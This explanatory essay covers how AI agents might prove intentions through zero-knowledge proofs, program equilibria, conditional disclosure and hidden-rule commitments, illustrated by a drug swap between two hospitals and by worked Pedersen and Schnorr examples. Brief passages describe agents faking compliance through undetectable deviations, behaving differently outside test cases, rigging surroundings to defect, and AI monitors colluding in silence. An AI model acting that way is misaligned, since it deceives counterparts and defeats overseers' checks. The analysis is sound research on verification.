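# Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs about one's own intentions

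## What it would mean to prove an intention

Selective disclosure means revealing chosen facts about oneself in a form that others can check, while withholding the rest. Applied to intentions, it would let someone prove that they intend to keep an agreement without revealing anything else in their mind. Humans have never been able to do this directly. A mind that runs as software might be able to, because it exists as a set of files, and cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to prove that hidden data has a certain property without revealing anything more about it. This is called a zero-knowledge proof. How much such a proof could support a promise depends on what an intention is and what the people relying on the promise need to know.

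Suppose two hospitals, one in Lyon and one in Turin, leave their purchasing to software agents. Each hospital has a surplus of a drug the other needs, and the agents agree to swap them. Both trucks have to leave the same night, so neither side will learn what the other sent until it is too late to recall its own truck, and suing in a foreign court would cost more than the few pallets are worth. Each agent suspects that the other plans to keep its own stock and accept the delivery. Either could settle the other's doubts by handing over a complete copy of itself for examination. But that copy also contains the top price its hospital would pay for fifty other medicines, the shortages it is hiding from suppliers, and a good deal of information about patients, so neither wants to reveal it all for one swap.

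### The commitment problem

Suppose each hospital values its own surplus at 1 and the other's at 3. In each cell of the table, Lyon's payoff comes first.

| | Turin ships | Turin keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Lyon ships** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lyon keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Turin ships, Lyon gets 4 by keeping and 3 by shipping. If Turin keeps, Lyon gets 1 by keeping and 0 by shipping. Whatever Turin does, Lyon does better by keeping. Turin is in the same position, so both keep and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by shipping.

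This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma requires only that the temptation to cheat a cooperator (*T*, here 4) exceed the reward for mutual cooperation (*R*, 3), which must exceed the punishment for mutual defection (*P*, 1), which must exceed the sucker's payoff (*S*, 0). Any simultaneous exchange, including ordinary trade, meets this condition when each side values the other's goods at *k* times its own, with *k* greater than 1.

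Taking turns does not help. David Hume described two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Once the first farmer has been helped, he has nothing to gain by returning the help tomorrow. The second farmer foresees this and stays home, and both lose their harvests. Talking does not help much either. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) restates the standard result that mere assertion loses its credibility once people have a reason to lie, so listeners dismiss even honest speakers.

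The hospitals lack commitment, meaning a promise or plan that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible, detectable or harmful to whoever breaks it. (Cryptographers use the same word for a short string that fixes a hidden value, which is better called a cryptographic commitment.) Societies usually make promises reliable from outside, through contracts and reputations. Thomas Schelling, quoted in the essay *Precommitments*, pointed out that the right to be sued is valuable because nobody lends to a person who cannot be taken to court. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, observes that reputation can mislead, because an agent that expects the stakes to rise has reason to be honest while they are low, whatever it intends to do later.

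The alternative is to look inside the agent. *Precommitments* illustrates the value of this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a traveler stranded in the desert. A driver who can read faces perfectly offers him a ride in return for $1,000, payable in the city. If the traveler always recalculates what is best for himself, he will have no reason to pay once he arrives, so the driver, who can see this, leaves him there. A traveler who keeps promises gets the ride, and nobody in the story objects to whatever else the driver may read in his face.

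### An intention as something one can check

Seeing someone's intention does not establish that they will act on it. The philosopher David Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance but without certainty, and contrasted them with transparent players, whose intentions everyone can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect transparent players to carry out their intentions if they would gain by ignoring them when the time comes. Turin's agent might sincerely intend at noon to ship at midnight, then reconsider when midnight arrives.

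For purposes of proof, an intention is a stable disposition to act in a specified way in specified circumstances. It is a fixed rule that makes the agent the kind of agent it is, rather than a passing resolve. This definition is close to Michael Bratman's influential philosophical account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman holds that intentions differ from even the strongest desires because they control conduct and because we are disposed to keep them without reconsideration. These features let people plan around one another.

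Intentions in Bratman's sense can change with circumstances. Someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday will drop the plan if a child falls ill, and nobody would accuse them of lying. A provable intention must therefore state its exceptions, such as a plan to ship a drug unless the regulator recalls it or the road is closed. Each exception Turin's agent adds makes the promise less useful to Lyon, but leaving one out may bind the agent to something foolish.

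In a hand-written program, such a disposition is a passage of code, and a competent reader could find the lines that release the truck. A neural network has no such lines. It has weights, which are numbers set by training that normally stay fixed while the network runs, and activations, which are numbers that a particular input produces for a moment. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places standing attitudes in the weights and currently active ones in the activations. An agent built around a network also carries instructions, notes and a history of what it has been told. If someone deletes "honor all swaps" from the notes, the agent may keep the stock even though its weights are unchanged. A proof about the weights alone would miss this, so the proof has to cover the code, weights and current state together.

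*Precommitments* argues that any commitment an AI makes must show up somewhere in its programming, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone else can read it. Chalmers stresses that it is not enough to find which concepts are active in a system. The concepts of keeping and of stock might be active in Lyon's agent because it plans to keep the stock, because it fears that Turin will, or because it is reminding itself not to. *Commitment and credibility* adds that large networks trained in different ways may be as opaque to one another as brains are, and perhaps more so, since humans share an evolutionary history. To get round this, a reader's comment on the essay suggested running a copy of the other agent in invented scenarios where it could betray you and watching what it does. This suits a definition in terms of dispositions, because it requires no theory of what the activations mean. But it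 does require having a copy of the other agent, which the hospitals were trying to avoid.

Philosophers dispute whether intentions are definite enough for anyone to verify. Some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe deny that an intention is a mental state, and Chalmers notes that when a theory bases a state's content on how a system uses it, the content is often indeterminate. The working definition avoids part of this dispute. For example, one can check a thermostat's disposition to switch on the heating below a certain temperature without deciding whether thermostats want anything.

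### Why a brain is different

A person has dispositions too, but no file contains them. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out what a man, Karl, believes and desires from the complete physical facts about him. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, since nobody has those facts. As of 2020, years of work had not produced a satisfactory emulation of even the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Chalmers argues that we can have nearly all the corresponding facts about AI systems.

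People have found substitutes, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo call "mental proofs". These are visible actions that certify invisible facts about the mind behind them. One kind separates sincere people from fakers because, on balance, it benefits someone who means it and harms someone who doesn't. Another kind can be done only by someone who knows a certain thing. A good apology combines the two. It is detailed enough to show that the offender understands what went wrong, and it takes enough effort to show that the friendship was worth the trouble.

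Mental proofs are a form of selective disclosure, since the apology reveals two facts about a mind without revealing the rest. They are also rough, and they depend on thinking taking effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments in which people rated apologies as less sincere, and forgave less readily, when the offender had relied heavily on AI to write them. Light use, such as correcting the spelling, had no such effect. When anyone can produce a thoughtful page without effort, and a software agent can produce thousands, such a page proves very little about its sender.

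### Saying, showing, proving and vouching

Turin's agent has four ways to reassure Lyon's, and it is easy to run them together.

It can say that it will ship. This exposes nothing and earns almost nothing, because a cheat would say the same.

Turin's agent can show the evidence by handing over its code, weights and memory. Lyon can then run any tests it likes without trusting anyone else, but it will also learn what Turin pays for insulin.

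It can prove a single property of itself. If the method works, Lyon learns only that the property holds and does not have to take anyone's word for it.

Or it can find an outside body to vouch for it. That body examines the agent in private and signs a statement. Lyon again learns only one fact, but it must now trust the examiner to be honest and competent, and Turin must trust the examiner to keep what it learns private. Lyon's screen may show the same green tick beside a sentence as it would for a proof, but this tick could be false because the examiner lied or made a mistake.

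The prover makes a claim about itself, and the verifier checks it. The predicate is the exact yes-or-no property being claimed, and the witness is the secret data that makes the claim true, in this case the agent's internal state. If *f* is the predicate and *w* the witness, Turin's agent wants to convince Lyon's that *f*(*w*) = yes without revealing *w*. Wojtowicz and DeDeo trace the formal study of such exchanges to work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues in 1985, and give two conditions that a protocol must meet. It must be complete, meaning that a sincere prover can always convince the verifier. It must also be valid (cryptographers more often say "sound"), meaning that an insincere prover fails except with a probability that the parties can make as small as they like. A protocol can meet both conditions even if *f* is the wrong question, because neither condition concerns how the predicate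 connects to the world.

Choosing *f* takes care even in the hospitals' small case. If Turin's agent proves that it will ship no matter what, Lyon's agent does best to keep its own stock and collect 4. A useful predicate has to be conditional, such as "this agent ships the agreed drug by midnight if the other agent has proved that it follows the same rule, and otherwise keeps its stock". The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, describes conditional strategies of this type. They come from a branch of game theory about programs that read one another's code.

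The same group mentions that AIs might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. For the hospitals, this could mean a small program that controls the loading dock and holds nothing else in its memory. The witness would then be a page of rules instead of a whole mind, leaving hardly anything private to protect. But the larger agent still exists, and *Commitment and credibility* warns that a simple mechanism does not stop a clever owner from arranging the mechanism's surroundings so as to defect anyway, for instance by filling the pallets with expired stock before the dock program sees them.

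### Three designs and two yardsticks

Designs that aim to prove an intention without exposing the mind fall into three families. In a cryptographic proof, the prover computes a mathematical object from its secret state, and the verifier can check that object without seeing the state. A sealed inspector is a person, program or device that sees the whole mind but reveals only one agreed answer. A certifier is an institution that examines the evidence in private and publishes a verdict. A closely related design, escrow, keeps evidence sealed until an agreed event, such as a dispute.

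*Commitment and credibility* considers a very large arbitrator that many AI systems would build together and that would only verify intentions, not punish. It would probably have to be far more capable than the agents it examines, and the essay expresses doubt that the extra trade would always justify building it.

Two questions apply to every design: how much reliance it earns, and how much it exposes.

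A rough calculation shows when an agent should rely on such a proof. Let *p* be the probability that an agent that passes the check will do what it promised. If both agents have bound themselves by the conditional rule, neither plans to take the delivery and keep its own stock, so each either swaps or doesn't. Swapping yields *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average, and not swapping yields *P*. Lyon should go ahead when *p* exceeds (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*), which for the hospitals is one third. When each side values the other's goods *k* times as highly as its own, the threshold is 1/*k*. If *k* is three, a fairly unreliable proof is enough, but if the difference in value is only ten percent, *p* has to be above 0.9.

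Exposure is whatever the verifier, or anyone else, learns beyond the predicate. If *e* is the harm this does to the prover, the swap is worth making when 3*p* − *e* is greater than 1. Reading the whole mind might push *p* close to 1, but the swap gains each hospital only 2, so it isn't worth making if being read does more harm than that. A proof with *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1 leaves a gain of 1.6, which is most of what perfect trust would have brought. These figures somewhat overstate the case for such a proof, because the harm from exposure is hard to estimate. Nobody can take back a secret once it is out, and part of the harm may fall on patients who had no say in the swap.

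Almost nobody has tried to build this for AI. According to a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, research on verifying AI mostly concerns safety features and AI outputs, and little or no work exists on verifying what an AI voluntarily discloses about itself. The essay includes a request for examples of such work. Most of the relevant knowledge comes from cryptographers working on smart cards and confidential voting, economists studying what a buyer should infer when a seller stays quiet, and lawyers arguing over who may open a sealed file.

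## What a commitment gains from partial disclosure

Suppose an agent can prove any yes-or-no fact about its own mind, and nobody can fake such a proof. The value of these proofs then depends on how much agents could achieve by showing each other everything, and on how much of that they would still achieve if they showed less. Game theorists have studied full disclosure for more than twenty years, mostly with computer programs as the players.

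### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined a game in which each player submits a program that chooses for them. Each program is also a file that the other programs can read. Lyon and Turin could each submit the same short program, which ships if the other program's text is identical to its own and keeps otherwise.

Suppose the hospitals in Lyon and Turin both hand in the same program, which sends a truck if the other hospital's program has identical text and otherwise keeps its stock. Both trucks leave, and each hospital gets 3. If Turin hands in anything else, Lyon's program keeps its stock, and Turin gets at most 1. Neither hospital gains by switching programs alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. It produces cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no court and no reputation at stake.

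It works only because each program can read all of the other's code, which is what the hospitals wanted to avoid. It is also brittle, since two honest hospitals whose engineers used different spacing would both keep their stock. Andrew Critch and colleagues avoided this second problem with a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a formal proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of DupocBot each find this proof if the limit on length is generous enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement.

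DupocBot still needs the other program's code, but it uses only one fact about that code. In principle, the other side could supply a proof of that fact and keep the code private.

Disclosing some facts would not help, however. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the full text with a partial signal about the other program and asked when the signal makes any difference. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. They proved that if both players can do this, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, leaving aside randomized choices of program. For the hospitals, that means both keep their stock. Turin's agent could publish half its code and the name of its manufacturer and gain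 nothing if a version that planned to keep the stock could have published the same information.

Test results can fail for the same reason. If Lyon sees only how Turin's agent behaves on a list of test cases, the agent could still behave differently in any case not on the list. A useful proof has to cover how the agent behaves on the night of the swap.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. A more informative signal raised the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain, except in narrow ranges where the programs had very little information about each other. It also raised the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time. The experiments used small libraries of hand-written programs, so the result may not extend to other populations.

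### Bad bargains and threats

The same devices can sustain almost any arrangement. Tennenholtz defines a player's threat point as the most it can secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff. Each hospital's threat point is 1, because it can always keep its own stock. He proved that any achievable payoffs that give each player at least its threat point are the payoffs of some program equilibrium. The programs prescribe what everyone does, and if one player's program text differs, the others switch to actions that hold that player to its threat point.

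Suppose the prescribed programs have Lyon always ship and Turin ship with probability 0.4. Lyon gets 1.2 on average and Turin gets 3.6. The split favors Turin, but Lyon's agent would get only 1 by submitting a different program, so it has no reason to switch. Mutual refusal also remains an equilibrium, so being able to make binding commitments doesn't settle which ones people will make.

Some commitments benefit everyone who makes them but harm others. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by charging less, so the monopoly price becomes the best one for all of them, even though customers may see the promise as a favor. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar worry about AI agents assigned to report each other's misconduct. If each agent is tempted to report,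 a pact of silence is mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and better proofs would make the pact easier to keep.

According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the idea that a player can benefit from an irreversible commitment that serves as a threat goes back to Thomas Schelling in 1956. A proof that an agent will destroy its stock unless someone pays is no harder to check than a proof that it will ship the stock.

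If both sides commit to a demand, both can end up with nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant's program can read the other's. Suppose each person thinks the other has probably sent a program that yields to an unconditional demand. Each person's best choice is then a program that always names their own favorite slot, so both send one and they never meet. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't help, because they have already been chosen and neither has an instruction to yield.

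If one person can prove such a demand before the other has chosen a program, the second person must choose between 1 and 0, and takes the 1. This rewards whoever is first to prove they won't yield. The second person could bind herself in advance to refuse every such demand, but if the first has done the same, they again fail to meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which each program works out the default outcome. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs contain the same rule for improving on it, they follow that rule. In the example, they could turn every clash into slot 3, so that each person gets 1 instead of 0. Under fairly mild assumptions, including that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate, each player does at least as well by accepting such a rule. The remedy reduces the harm from a failed threat, but it doesn't help someone who has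 already given in.

### Disclosing only to those who are bound

The hospitals know what each outcome is worth to the other. In other cases, the parties often don't know this, and the secret is the thing they are bargaining over. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries on the brink of war over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. The winner takes the whole territory, worth 1. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and country 1 can't tell which.

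Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.7, peace is certain and it keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, a weak country 2 accepts and leaves it 0.7, while a strong one fights and leaves it 0.1. The low offer is worth 0.58 to country 1 on average, so it makes that offer, and there is a war if country 2 is strong.

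*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), a longer version of the paper, gives the general condition. Country 1 makes the low offer whenever it puts the probability that country 2 is strong below (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>)/(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>), where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> are country 2's chances of winning when strong and when weak, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of war. With these numbers, the threshold is two thirds.

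The war is wasteful, since any share for country 2 between 0.7 and 0.9 would leave both countries better off than fighting. A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to count its tanks, but they would also see which of two places is its weak point. Suppose that if country 1 launched a surprise attack on the weak point, it would gain 0.1 and country 2 would lose 0.15, but if it attacked the other place, it would lose 0.2. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, but it would attack if a full inspection revealed the weak point, so a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights.

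In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player has a type, meaning everything it privately knows, and all players start from the same probabilities over types. Each player then submits a device that takes the other devices as input and determines which players learn its owner's type and what action its owner takes. Disclosure is verifiable, so players can't disclose a type they don't have.

The commitment devices respond to one another rather than to the resulting actions, which prevents contradictions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate such a contradiction with two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50, since no pair of prices could satisfy both promises.

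To reach a particular outcome, the players settle on a plan for what everyone will do for each combination of types. Each player's device discloses that player's type only to players who have submitted the prescribed device. If all the devices match the prescribed one, each carries out its player's part of the plan. If one player's device doesn't match, the others punish that player.

The theorem concerns payoffs that meet two conditions. A payoff is feasible if some plan produces it. It is interim individually rational if no player, knowing its own type but not the others', could expect to do better by walking away and taking the punishment. In symbols, let *x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) be the payoff that player *j* expects when its type is *t*<sub>j</sub>. The other players must have a punishment *τ*, which may depend on their own types, such that for every *t*<sub>j</sub>

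*x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> E[*u*<sub>j</sub>(*t*, *a*, *τ*) | *t*<sub>j</sub>],

where *a* is whatever *j* does in response and *u*<sub>j</sub> is its payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the payoffs players can get in equilibrium are exactly those that meet both conditions.

To prove this, suppose player *j* submits some other device. The remaining players still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate the punishment, but they tell *j* nothing. Player *j* can then expect at most the right-hand side of the inequality, which is no more than it would have had by complying. The argument requires that *j* not know the others' types, because a player who knew them might find a way to profit from the punishment. Conversely, no equilibrium can leave a player with less than it could get by deviating.

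In earlier work on commitment without verifiable disclosure, a payoff also had to be incentive compatible, meaning that no type could gain by posing as another. Françoise Forges proved the corresponding result in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). This condition rules out some attractive agreements. Suppose the countries want to divide the territory according to the odds, with 0.8 for a strong country 2 and 0.4 for a weak one. If country 1 had to take its rival's word, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.8. With verifiable disclosure, a weak country 2 has no strong army to show, so the condition is no longer needed.

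Country 2 can therefore open its bases on condition that country 1 has committed to offer 0.8 and not to exploit the weak point. The two countries avoid war, and each gets 0.1 more than it would have by fighting.

But country 1 still learns where the weak point is. These devices restrict who receives the information, but everyone who qualifies receives all of it. That is harmless within the model, where a binding promise covers every use country 1 could make of what it learns. To get the same protection, Turin's agent would have to foresee every use Lyon might make of Turin's price list and patients' records.

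The devices in the theorem also have to match exactly, like Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a more robust version that checks what the other programs would do, but with a small probability *ε* discloses and cooperates without checking. This keeps the programs from simulating one another forever, but makes them slightly exploitable. A player who cheats can gain at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent when *ε* is 0.01. A harder problem, which they acknowledge, is that sharing a program's source code may itself reveal the secrets the program is meant to protect.

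### Proving strength and nothing else

Country 2 can't show its strength without also showing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that if it could reveal only its chance of winning, it wouldn't need conditional disclosure to avoid the war. A zero-knowledge proof would make this partial disclosure possible. Here is how a strong country 2 would fare under each arrangement, using the numbers above.

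| | Country 1 | Strong country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No proof: offer of 0.3, then war | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Full inspection: offer of 0.7, then a surprise attack | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Proof of strength alone: offer of 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Proof of strength to a country 1 already bound to offer 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The proof prevents the war, but if country 1 is free to choose its offer afterward, it will offer just enough to be accepted. Country 1 then keeps all of the 0.2 that peace saves, and a strong country 2 does no better than if it had fought. Any burden in making the proof, or any information leaked by it, would be a reason for country 2 not to make one. To gain from the proof, country 2 should give it only to a country 1 that has already committed itself to a better offer. Country 1 has reason to make that commitment, because if it promises 0.8 to any rival that proves its strength and offers 0.3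 to the rest, it expects 0.60, against 0.58 with no proofs.

This also limits how much the proof may leak. If making the proof exposes country 2 to a harm of *e*, country 2 needs a share of at least 0.7 + *e*, and country 1 will concede no more than 0.9. A peaceful deal is possible as long as *e* is below 0.2, the total harm from the war.

A weak country 2 can't prove that it is strong, so country 1 will infer from its silence that it is weak. With these numbers the weak country loses nothing, since country 1 was going to offer it 0.3 anyway. But if country 1 had thought strength more than two thirds likely, it would have offered 0.7 whether country 2 was strong or weak, and a weak country 2 could have accepted. Once strong countries can prove their strength, a weak country 2 gets 0.3 in that case too.

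### Rules that nobody sees

In the war example, country 2 hides a fact about itself, while country 1's promise is public. Can country 1 hide its promise too?

The question comes up in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules, such as those of an auction, for turning what participants report into an outcome. A seller usually commits to her rules by announcing them, so that everyone will notice if she breaks them. But the announcement can reveal a good deal. For example, a buyer who knows what the seller believes about demand may be able to infer her costs from her price. She could leave the rules with a trusted go-between instead, but go-betweens can leak, as Goethe's lawyer did when Goethe was selling a manuscript.

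*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows that a seller can commit to her rules without announcing them or using a go-between. She first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rules, together with a zero-knowledge proof that they have certain properties, such as giving no buyer a reason to misstate what the item is worth to him. The buyers then report their values. Finally, the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from her hidden rules and those reports. If the hidden rule is a price of 75 and the only buyer reports a value of 60, he learns only that the price is above 60, and he can be sure that she didn't raise it after hearing his report.

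Their definition of hiding uses a guessing game. For any two sets of rules that both have the announced properties, a program tries to tell from the seller's messages which set she is using. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that it outputs "the first" when she is using the first, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the probability that it outputs "the first" when she is using the second, |*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>| must be at most *ε*. This bound must hold before the buyers report, and also after the sale whenever the two sets of rules would have led to the same outcome. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover what the outcome itself reveals.

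The committing requirement protects the buyers by binding the seller, in effect, to rules settled before she hears the reports. Whatever strategy she follows, there must be such a set of rules, with the announced properties, for which the probability that she passes every check yet announces a different outcome from the one the rules give is at most *ε*.

Both guarantees hold only against opponents whose computing time stays below some limit *B*. The protocol's designer can make *B* enormous and *ε* tiny with little extra work for honest participants. The guarantees also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Canetti and colleagues can build the protocol on any of four standard assumptions of this kind, including the one behind RSA, a widely used encryption method. No one has proved these assumptions, but much of the internet's security depends on them.

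Under these assumptions, the protocol works for any mechanism. Canetti and colleagues conclude that disclosure is "not an essential part" of commitment. People had conflated the two because announcing a rule was the usual way to commit to it.

### From a mechanism to a policy

An agent's policy is a rule that turns what it observes into what it does, so it formally resembles a mechanism closely. An earlier version of the paper also covered players who commit to hidden strategies and prove only some of their properties. The paper's definition of commitment suits minds that nobody can read, because it doesn't require the seller's strategy to contain any recognizable set of rules. If she passes the checks, some rules with the right properties were in force, even if an expert dissecting her strategy couldn't have found them.

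The protocol exposes cheating but leaves the punishment to someone else. That may be enough for an auction house, which can lose customers or be taken to court. Lyon can't recall its truck or afford to sue, so it gains little from learning a day later that Turin cheated. Announcing an auction's winner is also close to carrying out the decision, since whoever the auctioneer names has won. Turin's agent could prove that its hidden policy produces the answer "ship" while the truck stays in the yard. Lyon would need something that connects the policy's answer to the actual shipment.

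The inputs also differ in who can see them. In a sale, everyone sees the reports and can check that the outcome follows from them, but an agent acts on messages, memories and sensor readings that others can't see or confirm. If Turin's agent has promised to ship unless the regulator recalls the drug, Lyon can't learn from a proof about the agent's policy whether there has been a recall.

Finally, someone has to write down the property and prove it. For auctions, economists largely agree on which properties matter and how to state them. Canetti and colleagues exclude cases where people want to check that a rule respects the spirit of a law rather than its letter, because there is then no exact statement to prove. "Bargains in good faith" is likely such a case. They also argue that a designer who knows her mechanism has a property must have a proof of it, because she could not know it otherwise.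 That is reasonable for an auction with a page of rules, but the developers of a neural network may be confident that it will honor its swaps because it honored ten thousand in tests, and still have no proof to put into the protocol.

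## How a mind could prove one property and reveal nothing else

The seller in Canetti and colleagues' auction needs one tool that commits her to her rules without revealing them, and another that proves those rules have a stated property. Both tools work on any data that can be written as numbers, so Turin's agent could in principle use them on its own files.

### Fixing a secret without showing it

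A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope left on the table. It must be hiding, meaning the published string reveals nothing about the value inside, so that Turin's agent can protect its secrets. It must also be binding, meaning whoever published it can't later produce a different value that fits. Lyon's agent needs this because otherwise Turin could commit to one set of weights and prove things about another.

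Torben Pedersen's method, one of the standard ones, can be shown with small numbers. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, and the numbers 2 and 3 are public. To commit to the value 5, Turin picks a random blinding number, say 4, and publishes 2<sup>5</sup> · 3<sup>4</sup>, which is 16. To open the commitment later, Turin reveals 5 and 4, and Lyon checks that they give 16.

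Even with unlimited computing power, Lyon can't work out the value from 16, because every value from 0 to 10 has exactly one blinding number that produces it. The value 0 with blinding number 6, for example, also gives 16. Turin could use the same fact to cheat, by committing to 5 and opening the commitment as 0. To find the blinding number for 0, it would have to know which power of 2 equals 3. In this small example, anyone can find by trial that it is the eighth, but real systems use groups with around 2<sup>255</sup> elements, where every known method on ordinary computers is far too slow.

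So the hiding is unconditional, while the binding depends on a problem being hard to solve. For a promise between two minds, this is better than the reverse, because the binding only has to last until both trucks have arrived, but the secrets may matter for decades.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply Pedersen's method to the weights of language models, and they point out that weights rounded to whole numbers have few possible values. Without the blinding number, someone who suspected what a row of weights contained could compute its commitment and check whether it matched.

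### A proof small enough to check by hand

Claus Schnorr's protocol lets someone prove that they know a secret number. This example still uses arithmetic modulo 23, where the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat. So 2 has order 11, and exponents count modulo 11. Turin's secret is *x* = 7, and its public value is *y* = 2<sup>7</sup>, which is 13.

1. Turin picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends *t* = 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
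2. Lyon picks a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. Turin answers with *s* = *r* + *cx* = 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. Lyon checks that 2<sup>*s*</sup> equals *t* · *y*<sup>*c*</sup>. The left side is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. On the right, 13<sup>3</sup> is 12 modulo 23, and 16 · 12 = 192, which is also 8.

The protocol is complete, since 2<sup>*r* + *cx*</sup> always equals 2<sup>*r*</sup> · (2<sup>*x*</sup>)<sup>*c*</sup> and an honest prover therefore always passes.

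The protocol is sound because anyone who can answer two different challenges for one *t* can calculate the secret. If Turin had received the challenge 5 after sending the same *t*, its answer would have been 4 + 35 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. The two answers differ by 3 and the two challenges by 2, so 2*x* = 3 modulo 11, and the only solution is 7. Someone who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for only one challenge in eleven, and in a group of realistic size the chance of guessing the right one is negligible. If Turin ever uses the same *r* for two different challenges, Lyon can do the same calculation and find the secret.

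An ordinary run gives Lyon a transcript that its own agent could have written without knowing the secret. The agent can do this by working in the wrong order, first picking *s* = 5 and *c* = 2 and then solving for the *t* that passes the check. It needs 2<sup>5</sup> = *t* · 13<sup>2</sup>, which is 9 = 8*t* modulo 23, and *t* = 4 works because 32 is 9 modulo 23. The transcript (4, 2, 5) passes the check and is exactly what Turin would have produced with *r* = 2. There are 121 transcripts that pass, and Turin's method and the agent's produce each of them with the same probability.

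A proof is zero-knowledge when a program that lacks the secret, called a simulator, can produce the same transcripts as the real prover. A transcript therefore contains nothing about the secret that Lyon couldn't have generated alone. Lyon was convinced because it received *t* before choosing *c*, but a recording of the exchange would convince nobody else because it can't prove that order.

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) states the general definition, which is more demanding because the simulator has to work for any efficient verifier, including one that departs from the protocol to extract information. Schnorr's simulator above works when Lyon picks its challenges at random, but a verifier that calculates them from *t* requires extra precautions. In the ZKTorch system, the simulator also gets a trapdoor, a secret number left over from the setup. Anyone who held the trapdoor could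 forge proofs. The usual safeguard is to have many people generate the setup jointly, so that nobody can recover the trapdoor as long as at least one of them was honest.

Under the Fiat–Shamir method, Lyon doesn't have to be online to send a challenge. Turin calculates the challenge by hashing *t* with a function whose output it can't control, then sends everything in a single message. Any verifier can then check the proof independently, as *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) notes.

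### From a secret number to a whole model

Schnorr's protocol proves that Turin knows a secret. Here the secret is an entire neural network, and Lyon wants to verify that it has a certain property. In the usual approach, described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, the prover rewrites the computation as a circuit *C*, a long list of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. Both sides know the input *x* and the result *y*, and the prover shows that it holds a witness *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

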